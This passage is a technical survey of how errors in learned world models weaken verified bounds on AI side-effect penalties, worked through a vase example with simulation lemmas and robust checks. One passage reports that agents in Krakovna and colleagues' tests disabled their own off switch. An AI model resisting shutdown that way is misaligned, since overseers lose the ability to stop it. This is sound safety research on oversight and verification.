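# How errors in a learned world model carry into verified bounds on side effects

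## What a side-effect bound measures and where the learned model enters

In reinforcement learning, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase, or a program removing a computer virus might delete files unnecessarily. Designers cannot list every such change in advance. One response is a side-effect penalty, an amount subtracted from the agent's reward that grows with how much its actions change what it could still reach or achieve afterwards.

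Computing that penalty requires two predictions, one of the world after the agent acts and one of the world if it had done nothing. In small test worlds, a perfect simulator can supply both. A robot in a real building has no such simulator, so it must learn a model from data, and the model will be wrong somewhere. If someone uses the learned model to prove that the penalty stays below some limit, how well that limit holds in the building depends on how the model's errors affect the calculation. An error that is tiny over one step may grow over a thousand.

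### The decision process and the learned model

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, with a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function p(z | x, a) gives the probability that action a in state x leads to state z, and nothing that happened before x affects this probability. A reward function r scores states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value in a state is the expected sum of the rewards it collects from there on, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Work on side effects adds a "noop" action, in which the agent does nothing for one step.

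A world model is a learned substitute for p that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability distribution over next states. Camera images seldom give the state in usable form, so many world models include an encoder, a learned function that maps each observation to a smaller internal description called the latent state. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains such a model to predict both the reward and the distribution over next latent states. All planning then uses only latent states, so no later calculation can recover information the encoder dropped.

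A small example will make the definitions concrete. A robot has to cross a room to a goal. The direct way leads through a narrow gap beside a vase, and each pass through the gap breaks the vase with probability 0.10. A detour is longer and safe. Nobody can mend a broken vase. If one ignores where the robot stands, this world has just two states, intact and broken. The robot's learned model puts the chance of breakage at 0.02. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

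### Distances between predictions

Measuring the model's error requires a distance between the true distribution over next states and the predicted one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For one pass through the gap, it is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08.

Total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If the robot rolls exactly 1.00 metre and the model predicts exactly 1.01, the two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the model predicted 50 metres. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.01 metres. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of a world that randomly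 adds or subtracts a number c₁ and a model that uses c₂ instead. The Wasserstein distance between them is |c₁ − c₂|, while total variation is 1 whenever the two sets of outcomes don't overlap. Using the Wasserstein distance requires first choosing a distance between states. This is easy for positions in a room, but no physical measurement gives the distance between an intact vase and a broken one.

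The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function 3x has constant 3. In a gridworld that Asadi and colleagues describe, the constant is 2, because two robots on neighbouring squares can finish two squares apart if both move up and a wall stops one of them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest amount by which the expected value of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can differ between them. Dividing a value function by its Lipschitz constant gives one such function, so an error in predicted states can become an error in predicted value.

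### Three penalties

Reachability measures how easily the agent can still get somewhere. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y. At γ = 0.99, a target exactly ten steps away has reachability of about 0.90. A target that no policy can reach has an infinite N and reachability 0. The same quantity satisfies a recursion: R(y; y) = 1, and for every other x

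R(x; y) = γ max over a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y).

At γ = 1, reachability becomes the greatest achievable probability of ever arriving at y.

A first attempt at a penalty would be 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting from the current state s back to a comparison state b, the baseline. This measure has no sense of scale. Any irreversible act costs the full 1, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability repairs this by averaging over all target states:

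d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Each term is the reduction in the reachability of one target against the baseline, and increases count as zero. In the vase world, the robot can reach both states while the vase is intact but only one once it is broken. If the robot breaks the vase, the term is 1 for the target "intact" and 0 for the target "broken", so the average is ½ at every discount factor. With two vases and four states, Krakovna and colleagues calculate a penalty of (1 + γ)/4 for breaking one vase. The same calculation gives (1 + 2γ)/4 for breaking both, so breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty.

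In their gridworld experiments, the agent must push a box aside, and the short route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. Agents with the simpler penalty took that route whatever the baseline, while agents with the relative reachability penalty avoided it.

Attainable utility replaces target states with reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. The auxiliary value V_i(s) is the best achievable return for the i-th of them from state s, and the penalty, in its averaged form, is

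d(s; b) = (1/n) Σ_i |V_i(b) − V_i(s)|.

The 2019 paper compares the auxiliary value of taking an action with that of taking the noop in the same state, then sums the changes and divides by a scale factor. If one auxiliary reward is for having flowers in the vase and another is for standing at the charger, breaking the vase might lower the first value from 0.9 to 0 and leave the second unchanged. With a scale factor of 2, the penalty would be 0.45.

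This penalty counts increases in auxiliary values as much as decreases. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off can raise its auxiliary values by disabling the switch, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that. The 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues support this reasoning for one baseline. With that baseline, agents with decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the off switch, while agents with the absolute versions left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues also note that the absolute versions hinder desirable changes as well as undesirable ones.

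The third penalty starts from a different question: why do side effects matter at all? The answer of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. After the current task, with no reset, the agent faces an unknown second task of reaching some goal state, and a distribution F (uniform over states in the paper) says how likely each goal is. The agent receives an auxiliary reward in proportion to

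Σ_i F(i) E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(b))],

where N_i(s) is the number of steps that the optimal policy for goal i needs from s. Because of the maximum, a future task pays only when both the agent and an imaginary reference agent starting from the baseline have arrived. The agent gains nothing by keeping alive an option that would have lapsed anyway, such as food that a person is about to eat. The penalty is whatever part of this reward the agent forfeits by departing from the baseline.

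In a deterministic world, each term equals the smaller of the two reachabilities, and the forfeited part is exactly the corresponding term of relative reachability, so the two penalties create the same incentives. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a goal is one step or three steps away with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. Its reachability is about 0.81, but the expression with the maximum is about 0.77 even when the agent is in the baseline state, because it depends on the slower of two independent runs. A limit proved for one of these penalties in a world with chance therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

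### Choosing the baseline

All three penalties need a baseline state b, and the choice of b changes the agent's incentives. The starting state is the simplest choice, but it holds the agent responsible for every change in its environment, including those it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in 2018 in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt, because earlier states become unreachable once the customer eats the meal.

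An alternative baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the interference but creates a new problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise smash it. The vase is broken in the baseline state, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best strategy is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

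In the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, b is the state that would have followed the previous state if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts.

Delayed damage slips through this version. Suppose the robot's elbow sets the vase rocking and it falls two steps later. By then the vase would fall even if the robot did nothing, so b contains a broken vase too and the comparison shows no difference. The remedy is to let the model run forward from both s and b under the noop action and to compare what the agent could achieve along the two runs. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues, a weighted average

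RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k V_i(s_k)

takes the place of V_i(s), with s_k the state after k steps of doing nothing (for relative reachability, V_i is the reachability of the i-th target). These inaction rollouts cover all delays at once, with distant ones counting less.

The stepwise baseline has problems even with rollouts. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that must open a door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the episode. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, object that for an agent driving a car, "do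 nothing for one step" means letting go of the wheel. Both objections concern what the penalty ought to measure, so a perfect world model would not resolve them. But the stepwise version with rollouts also depends most on the model, because it needs two simulated futures for every action.

### A proof inside the model

To verify a side-effect bound is to have a checker, a program that examines the model exhaustively or constructs a proof about it, establish that the expected penalty stays below a stated limit. Such a proof is about the model. Carrying it to the world takes a second term:

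penalty in the world ≤ limit proved in the model + allowance for the gap between model and world.

In the vase world, the model predicts an expected penalty of 0.02 × ½ = 0.01 for one pass through the gap, but the true figure is 0.10 × ½ = 0.05. A checker with a limit of 0.02 correctly applies the model and approves the move, yet the true expected penalty is two and a half times the limit. The allowance for model error would have to be at least 0.04, the difference between the true and predicted penalties. The checker can't calculate this difference because the model doesn't contain the true probability of breakage. A large enough allowance would cover any error, but relative reachability never exceeds 1, so an allowance of 1 would make the bound vacuous, since it would hold whatever the robot did.

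Guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches defined by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divides the work in this way. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A cap on a side-effect penalty fits well as a safety specification, since the forms they list include inequalities on reachability probabilities. They also grade each part. A trained black-box simulator is Level 1 on a scale for world models that runs from 0 to 5, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is Level 9 out of 10 for verifiers. A project can therefore pair an excellent verifier with a poor model, and the guarantee is then only as good as the model. To address this, they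 propose including the model's own uncertainty in the proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model should meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 37%. The formula accounts for the guarantee weakening over long horizons, but it takes ε as given and treats "wrong" as all or nothing, whereas a learned model tends to be slightly off at nearly every step. The distances defined above are needed to measure how far off it is.

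### Where error enters

The encoder comes first in the chain, and its mistakes are the hardest to find later. Representation error occurs when the encoder maps different world states to the same latent state. For example, it may map an intact vase and a broken one to the same latent state because the vase takes up only a few pixels and doesn't help predict the task's reward. The computed penalty for breaking the vase is then 0, however good the predicted transitions are, and a checker that works on latent states cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

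An encoder can also shape the penalty more directly. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an encoder on 100,000 steps of random exploration in *SafeLife*, a family of gridworld levels based on the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The encoder compressed each view of the grid to a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward, so a flaw in the encoder changes what the penalty measures. The method still worked fairly well. In the task with randomly spawning cells, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. The agent earned less reward when the environments were more varied, and Turner and colleagues suspect that one number could no longer encode them all, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. These results are averages over training environments,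 so they are little guide to the worst case, which a certificate has to cover.

Transition error is an error in the model's transition probabilities, such as the 0.02 that should have been 0.10. It enters when the model predicts the state after the action, and again at every step of the reachability recursion, because each step uses p. To predict many steps ahead, the model's output is fed back in as its next input, so errors can accumulate. Asadi and colleagues call this by its established name, the compounding error phenomenon.

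Targets and rewards also need labels, which can be wrong, because someone or something has to decide whether a predicted state counts as "vase intact". In large state spaces the agent will almost never reach a target state exactly, so Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant in which a state at distance δ from the target earns a reward of e^(−δ). If δ is small between a room with a whole vase and the same room with a heap of shards, because most of the room looks the same, the agent loses almost no reward by breaking the vase. Attainable utility has the same weakness wherever a learned function supplies the auxiliary reward.

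The 2020 future-task experiments by Krakovna and colleagues give some evidence of how approximation affects these penalties, though they involved no world model. The experiments compared exact auxiliary values with a neural network's estimates. In three of the gridworlds, the agent caused no side effects with exact values, but with the network it caused an average of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 per episode. The network agents also used a lower discount factor (0.95 rather than 0.99), so estimation error may not be the only cause.

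The baseline is the last point where the learned model enters, and unlike at the others, errors here can't be corrected from experience within the episode. After acting, the robot can look at the room and correct its estimate of s, but it can never observe b, the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. Even a perfect simulator leaves some error in the baseline when the world involves chance. Wainwright and Eckersley compared two sets of 1,000 sampled inaction states, with no agent acting in either, and found a deviation of roughly 10% of the average number of stochastic cells.

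Most of the founding experiments avoided baseline error by design. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to compute the outcomes of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' planning agents also had perfect models, which they used to look nine steps ahead. More realistically, the 2020 future-task agents estimated the baseline from their own past experience of the noop action and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever they had never tried it. Krakovna and colleagues report results similar to those with an exact baseline, though their gridworlds are small. The assumption is harmless for a vase at rest but wrong for one that is already rocking.

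## How one-step errors grow into value errors, 2002 to 2024

The simulation lemma is the oldest way to calculate how much to allow for differences between the model and the world. It converts a bound on the model's one-step error into a bound on the error of any value computed with the model. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while studying exploration. In their algorithm, an agent explores an unknown Markov decision process, counts the outcomes of each action, and treats a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough. They needed the lemma to calculate how many tries were enough.

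Their version limits the error in each transition probability. Suppose the process has N states, the agent looks T steps ahead, and G is the largest return it could collect in that time. With discounting, if the error in every probability and reward is at most on the order of (ε/(NTG))², the model's value for every policy is within ε of the true value. The proof sets aside all paths that cross a very improbable transition, since together they contribute little to the value. On the remaining paths, the model's probability for each step is within a small factor of the true one. The number of visits that guarantees this accuracy grows as (NTG/ε)⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many visits.

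### The lemma and its proof

Later authors restated the lemma with a single error for the whole next-state distribution, and this is the form that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present. The world and the model share the same states, actions and discount factor, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every state and action, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so ε_T/2 is the largest share of probability the model can misplace in one step. Then, for every policy π and every state s,

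|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the value of π in the world and V̂ its value in the model. Because the two processes have the same states, the lemma covers errors in rewards and transitions but leaves out representation error.

The proof writes each value as one step's reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Subtracting the model's equation from the world's, and adding and subtracting one mixed term, gives

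V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ_z [P(z|s) − P̂(z|s)] V(z) + γ Σ_z P̂(z|s) [V(z) − V̂(z)],

where P(z|s) is the probability of moving from s to z under π, and R(s) is the expected reward. Each of the three parts has its own limit.

1. The reward difference is at most ε_R.
2. In the second part, every value V(z) lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V(z) changes nothing. If that constant is the midpoint of the range, no remaining value is larger in size than 1/(2(1 − γ)), and the second part is at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)).
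3. The third part is γ times a weighted average of the value errors at the next states. If Δ is the largest value error at any state, this part is at most γΔ.

Together these give Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

At γ = 0.99, the lemma multiplies the reward error by 100 and ε_T by 4,950. The transition term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that still matter under discounting. Luo and colleagues say this quadratic growth is why some algorithms roll a learned model forward fewer than ten steps at a time.

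### Where the recursion counts too much

If the model misplaces 0.01 of the probability at each step, the second part of the recursion above allows for the worst that this 0.01 could do over the entire future. The third part then starts again at the next state with the full probability of 1, which includes the 0.01 whose future the second part already counted. After 100 steps, the recursion has counted 100 × 0.01 = 1 as misplaced, which is the total probability, and after 200 steps it has counted 2.

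Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the looseness of the classical bound to this double counting, and they removed it by tracking what the two processes still have in common. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance. Take the part of the state distribution that world and model share after t steps. From any state in it, the two processes send at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the probability to the same places. The shared part therefore shrinks by at most that factor per step, and after t steps

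overlap ≥ (1 − ε_T/2)^t.

At one point, the published derivation takes a maximum over states where the argument needs a minimum, but the result holds with the minimum. If 0.01 of the probability is misplaced at each step, at least 37% of the probability still agrees after 100 steps and 13% after 200.

This has the same form as Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)^n, but here ε is a measurable quantity, the largest total variation distance over all states and actions.

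The simpler linear count is still used. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), for example, bounds the total variation distance after H steps by Hε, capped at 1, the largest possible value. With ε = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 after 100 steps, when the overlap bound is still 0.63.

### The tight bound

To get from probabilities to values, suppose the policy does better in the world than in the model (the opposite case is symmetric). At step t, the probability outside the overlap earns at most 1 in the world and at least 0 in the model. Inside the overlap, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. The difference in expected reward at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

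|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For very small errors, the new bound agrees with the classical lemma, which is its linear approximation around zero. For larger errors, the new bound levels off and never exceeds the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), while the classical bound keeps growing linearly.

An episode of H steps without discounting has its own pair of formulas. The classical argument gives ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4, and the overlap argument gives

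H − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H).

If the model's rewards are exact and it misplaces 0.01 of the probability at each step, the classical limit on the value error over 100 steps is 49.5 out of a possible 100, and the tight limit is 36.6. Over 1,000 steps, the classical limit is 4,995, which is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1,000. The tight limit is 900, which does rule out some errors, but few certificates could use a limit that loose.

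No tighter formula is possible under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found two processes whose values differ by exactly this much. In the first, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and each leads only back to itself. In the second, the rewarding state gives 1 − ε_R and moves to the zero-reward state with probability ε_T/2 per step. Starting from the rewarding state, the values are 1/(1 − γ) and (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)). The chance of leaving that state has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε_T/2). A smaller allowance therefore requires knowing more about the world or the model than the size of the one-step error.

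### From every policy to the best policy

The lemma compares the same policy in two processes. Reachability and auxiliary values are maxima over policies, and the best policy in the model may differ from the best one in the world. The lemma still covers these maxima because the same bound holds for every policy.

Let B be the bound on the difference between a policy's value in the world and its value in the model, and let W and Ŵ be the best achievable values in the world and in the model. The policy that achieves W in the world is worth at least W − B in the model, so Ŵ ≥ W − B. The policy that achieves Ŵ in the model is worth at least Ŵ − B in the world, so W ≥ Ŵ − B. Hence W and Ŵ differ by at most B.

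Acting on the policy that is best in the model is riskier than using the model only to estimate values. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the true best policy by 2B, because the model may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate the value of the second. A side-effect penalty avoids this doubling for each value it uses, because the robot only has to estimate how well it could restore the vase, without actually restoring it.

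The second half of the argument requires the bound to hold for the policy that looks best in the model, and that policy may look best only because of an error in the model. For example, the policy might be to stand beside a broken vase and wait.

### A vase that mends itself

In the vase world, the true reachability of "intact" from "broken" is 0. Suppose the learned model nevertheless gives the broken vase a probability p of mending at each step, whatever the robot does. The basic counting estimator in Luo and colleagues' survey can easily produce this error, because it assigns equal probability to every next state when it has no data on a state and action. In a world with only two states, a robot that has never observed a broken vase would start with p = 0.5. R-MAX, an exploration algorithm in the same survey, treats an insufficiently tried action as leaving the state unchanged, which happens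 to be correct for a broken vase.

Writing x for the model's reachability of "intact" from "broken", the recursion from the previous section becomes x = γ(p + (1 − p)x), so

x = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.50 for p = 0.01 and 0.09 for p = 0.001. An error of one percentage point in one probability therefore makes half of the lost reachability appear recoverable. In 2002, Kearns and Singh used the same two-state process, with a payoff that takes about 1/p steps to arrive, to show that some returns take a long time to appear. With p = 0.01, the model's vase takes 100 steps on average to mend, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has more than a third of its weight.

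To compare this error with the bounds, we express reachability as a value. The target state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent never leaves the target once it arrives, and values are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, with ε_T/2 = p and no reward error, the classical lemma gives a bound of γp/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 when p = 0.01 and 0.099 when p = 0.001. The Lobel and Parr bound becomes γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which exactly equals the model's error. The mending vase is their worst case in reverse, since the model includes a false transition from a worthless state to a good one.

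| γ | p | Actual error, equal to the tight bound | Classical lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0089 | 0.0090 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 9.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

The error depends on the size of p relative to 1 − γ. It is about one half when the two are equal, and for any fixed positive p it approaches the full range as γ approaches 1.

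Two exact forms of the lemma explain the factor of two between 0.50 and 0.99. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, express the value error as a sum of one-step errors over the states that the policy visits in the world, with each error weighted by the model's values. In the world the vase stays broken for good, which amounts to 100 discounted steps. The model assigns a value of 1 to "intact" and 0.50 to "broken", so moving 0.01 of the probability from one to the other changes the value by about 0.005, and the product is 0.50. Jamieson, in a 2026 course on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, instead uses the model's visits and the world's values. In the model the vase stays broken for only about 50 discounted steps, but each misplaced 0.01 changes the value by the full 0.01 because a broken vase is worth 0 in the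 world. The product is again 0.50. The classical lemma multiplies the longer stay of 100 steps by the larger change of 0.01, which gives about 1.

Even the tight bound requires a very accurate model. To keep the error in reachability below 0.05 at γ = 0.99, the model may misplace no more than about 0.0005 of the probability per step. To be 95% confident that the model meets this limit on the single question of whether broken vases mend, an observer would have to watch about 5,600 steps without seeing one mend.

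### Checking every model in an error set

To use the simulation lemma, a checker computes one value from one model and then adds an allowance for the model's error. Alternatively, the model itself can include the uncertainty, and the checker can account for every possibility it allows. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. A robust Markov decision process is more general and gives each state and action a set C(x, a) of possible next-state distributions, for example all those within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the model's prediction.

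The checker doesn't have to try the models one by one. If the sets for different states and actions are independent of each other, a modified recursion finds the least reachability that any of the models allows:

R_low(x; y) = γ max over a of min over q in C(x, a) of Σ_z q(z) R_low(z; y).

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper limit, R_high. If the true transition probabilities lie in the sets, the true reachability lies between the lower and upper limits.

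In the vase world, suppose the model estimates the chance of mending at 0.01 and the set allows an error of 0.01 either way, so the chance lies between 0 and 0.02. The reachability of "intact" is 0 at the low end and 0.66 at the high end, so the checker returns the range from 0 to 0.66. The tight form of the lemma gives 0.50 plus or minus 0.50 for the same model and error, which is almost the entire scale. The lower end of the checker's range, which here equals the true value of 0, matters more for a side-effect certificate because the checker uses it to determine how much the robot may lose by breaking the vase.

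The set-based check does better because its result depends on where the misplaced probability could go. The lemma's bound must hold for the worst pair of processes with a given error, even if this particular model has no state where such an error could do much damage. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme case of this, in which a model has a total variation distance of 1 from the world and still gives the exact value of every policy. It also proves the reverse, that an arbitrarily small transition error can change which action looks best.

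These bounds hold only if the error set contains the true world. If the limits for mending had been set at 0.005 and 0.015, the checker would have reported a reachability between 0.33 and 0.60 and certified that a broken vase keeps at least a third of its former reachability. Its calculation would have been correct for those limits. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, object to robust methods because they often require an error set known in advance, which a learned model doesn't come with.

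Data can supply the set if there is enough of it. Zhu and colleagues sample every combination of state and action n times and allow all transition probabilities within a total variation distance of

a_n = √((D ln 2 + ln(4m/α))/(2n))

of the observed frequencies, where D is the number of states and m the number of combinations. The true process then lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α. For a vase world with two states, two actions and α = 0.05, a distance of 0.01 takes about 36,000 samples per combination, and 0.001 takes about 3.6 million. (The figure of 5,600 above is so much smaller because it concerns one event that never occurs.) One of the combinations is driving through the gap beside an intact vase. At a true breakage rate of 0.10, 36,000 passes would break some 3,600 vases.

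Zhu and colleagues then use the set to compare a proposed policy with a reference policy. They accept the proposal only if its predicted advantage exceeds an allowance for model error. This allowance still grows with the square of the horizon. Over 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 requires an allowance of 49.5 for each of the two policies, exactly the classical figure. A proposal would therefore need a predicted advantage of more than 99 out of a possible 100.

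### The demand for accuracy everywhere

The simulation lemma, its tight version and the robust recursion all need a limit on the error at every state and action. Luo and colleagues remark that such a limit is hard to achieve or assess in practice. A learning algorithm minimises the average error on its data, which come only from the states the agent visited. If the robot has always taken the detour, its records look the same whether going through the gap breaks vases 2% or 10% of the time, however many detours it takes.

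Zhu and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about diagnosing failures. They split an agent's loss into a part due to its decision rule and a part due to its world model. They then constructed a family of two-step worlds in which the split differs but the agent's records are identical, however many episodes it runs. If the total loss is c, any estimate of the decision rule's part is off by at least c/2 on average in at least one of these worlds. The world model can be perfect everywhere the agent has been, because the ambiguity can lie entirely in actions it never tried. Deliberate tests can resolve the ambiguity that passive observation leaves.

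One response is to estimate the errors that can be measured and make a weaker claim. *AURA* (2026), a study of memory for robot policies, computes a bound that relies on assumptions about worst-case errors over all reachable states, but it estimates those errors only on the states its policy visits. It therefore presents the result as a diagnostic and claims no formal guarantee.

Other work replaces the worst-case error in the theorem itself. A second simulation lemma in the survey by Luo and colleagues, based on analyses from 2018 to 2020, uses the average error on the training data plus a term for how far the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data. Both terms keep the factor 1/(1 − γ)². After rescaling to [0, 1] at γ = 0.99, the second term alone makes the bound vacuous once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies (a measure of how differently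 they choose actions) exceeds about 0.00001. A policy for restoring something the robot has never tried to restore is very unlikely to stay within that limit.

Dann and colleagues replace the requirement that the policies resemble each other with a requirement that the data cover whatever the policies might do. For each state, action and relevant policy, they divide the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state by the state-action pair's share of the data. Their coverage constant κ is the largest of these ratios. On the scale of reachability, the error is then at most γκ times the average total variation distance on the data. The discounted counts for a policy sum to 1/(1 − γ) and the shares sum to 1, so κ is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

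Suppose 1% of the data show the robot waiting beside a broken vase, the model gives the vase a 0.01 chance of mending, and the rest of the model is exact. The average error is only 0.0001. But a policy of waiting there spends 100 discounted steps in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, so κ is at least 10,000 and the bound is at least 0.99, which is no better than the classical figure. If the data contain no broken vases, κ is infinite, and Dann and colleagues say that the guarantee is void without coverage.

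Their remedy is to collect better data. They search for the most damaging policy by solving a second reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the model's one-step error, measured by the Wasserstein distance, so the agent learns to go where the model is least accurate. In a simulated 2D plane with a wall, a narrow gap and a strong wind inside the gap, random data covered the gap poorly, and the method directed new samples there until the model predicted the wind correctly. In five control environments whose training data under-represented the sensitive regions, the method reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary maximum-likelihood training, though the average error rose in one environment. The drawback for irreversible side effects is that the robot has to go to the real gap and break real vases to find out how often they break.

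Ariq and Ahmad require a model only to compare policies correctly. If it underrates two policies by the same amount, the difference between their values is still right. Their bound therefore contains only the part of the error that the two policies don't share, plus a term for how differently they move through the world. Side-effect penalties are also differences between values, so this kind of cancellation would help there too. In tests with 45 policies on each of two simulated walking and running tasks, the model's rankings agreed well with the real ones (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.96).

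Certifying those rankings was much harder. Ariq and Ahmad used real episodes to put confidence limits on each comparison. At the largest budget, 64 episodes for a pool of candidates, the limits were narrow enough to settle 13.2% of the decisions on one task and none on the other. They also trained ten policies per task further inside the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points on the task where the original policies' returns ranged from about 40 to 116, and by 29 points on the task where they ranged from 24 to 171. Optimising a policy inside a model can therefore lower its real returns even when the model ranks existing policies well. Taking the maximum in the definition of reachability is the same kind of optimisation.

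Zhu and colleagues also offer a method that takes less work than sampling every state and action. They predict the model's error for each proposed comparison, then use earlier comparisons with known outcomes to correct the prediction into an upper limit. If a new comparison comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its true error exceeds that limit with probability at most α. The procedure doesn't require a limit on the error at unvisited states. But the probability is an average over comparisons like the earlier ones, and the first opportunity to break something irreplaceable may not resemble any of them.

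## Bisimulation metrics and the states an abstraction may merge, from 2004

The simulation lemma compares two processes that have the same states, but an encoder usually merges many world states into one latent state. Merging is harmless only if the merged states don't differ in anything a later calculation depends on. Bisimulation is a strict test for this. Two states pass if, whatever the agent does, they give the same rewards and go on behaving alike.

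### The exact test and its weakness

Larsen and Skou defined bisimulation for probabilistic processes in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to Markov decision processes in 2003. It groups states so that, for every action, any two states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. An algorithm finds the largest such groups by starting with all states in one group and repeatedly splitting any group whose states differ in rewards or in these probabilities, until no such group remains.

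In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) use a four-state example to show how fragile this test is. In a vase version of their example, the robot stands before a narrow gap in state s and before a wider one in state t. Its only action, driving through, leads to u if the vase breaks and to v if it stays whole. The process then stays in u or v forever. The reward is 1 in v and 0 in the other three states.

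States s and t are bisimilar if both gaps break the vase with probability 0.10, but not if the wider gap breaks it with probability 0.0999. In that case, the exact test separates them as completely as it separates u from v. Learned probabilities almost never agree exactly, so almost no states in a learned model would qualify for merging.

### A distance in place of a yes or no

Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden had already turned the test into a distance for labelled processes in formal verification. Ferns and colleagues adapted the idea to processes with rewards. Their bisimulation metric is the solution d of

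d(x, y) = max over a of [(1 − γ)|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W_d(p(x, a), p(y, a))],

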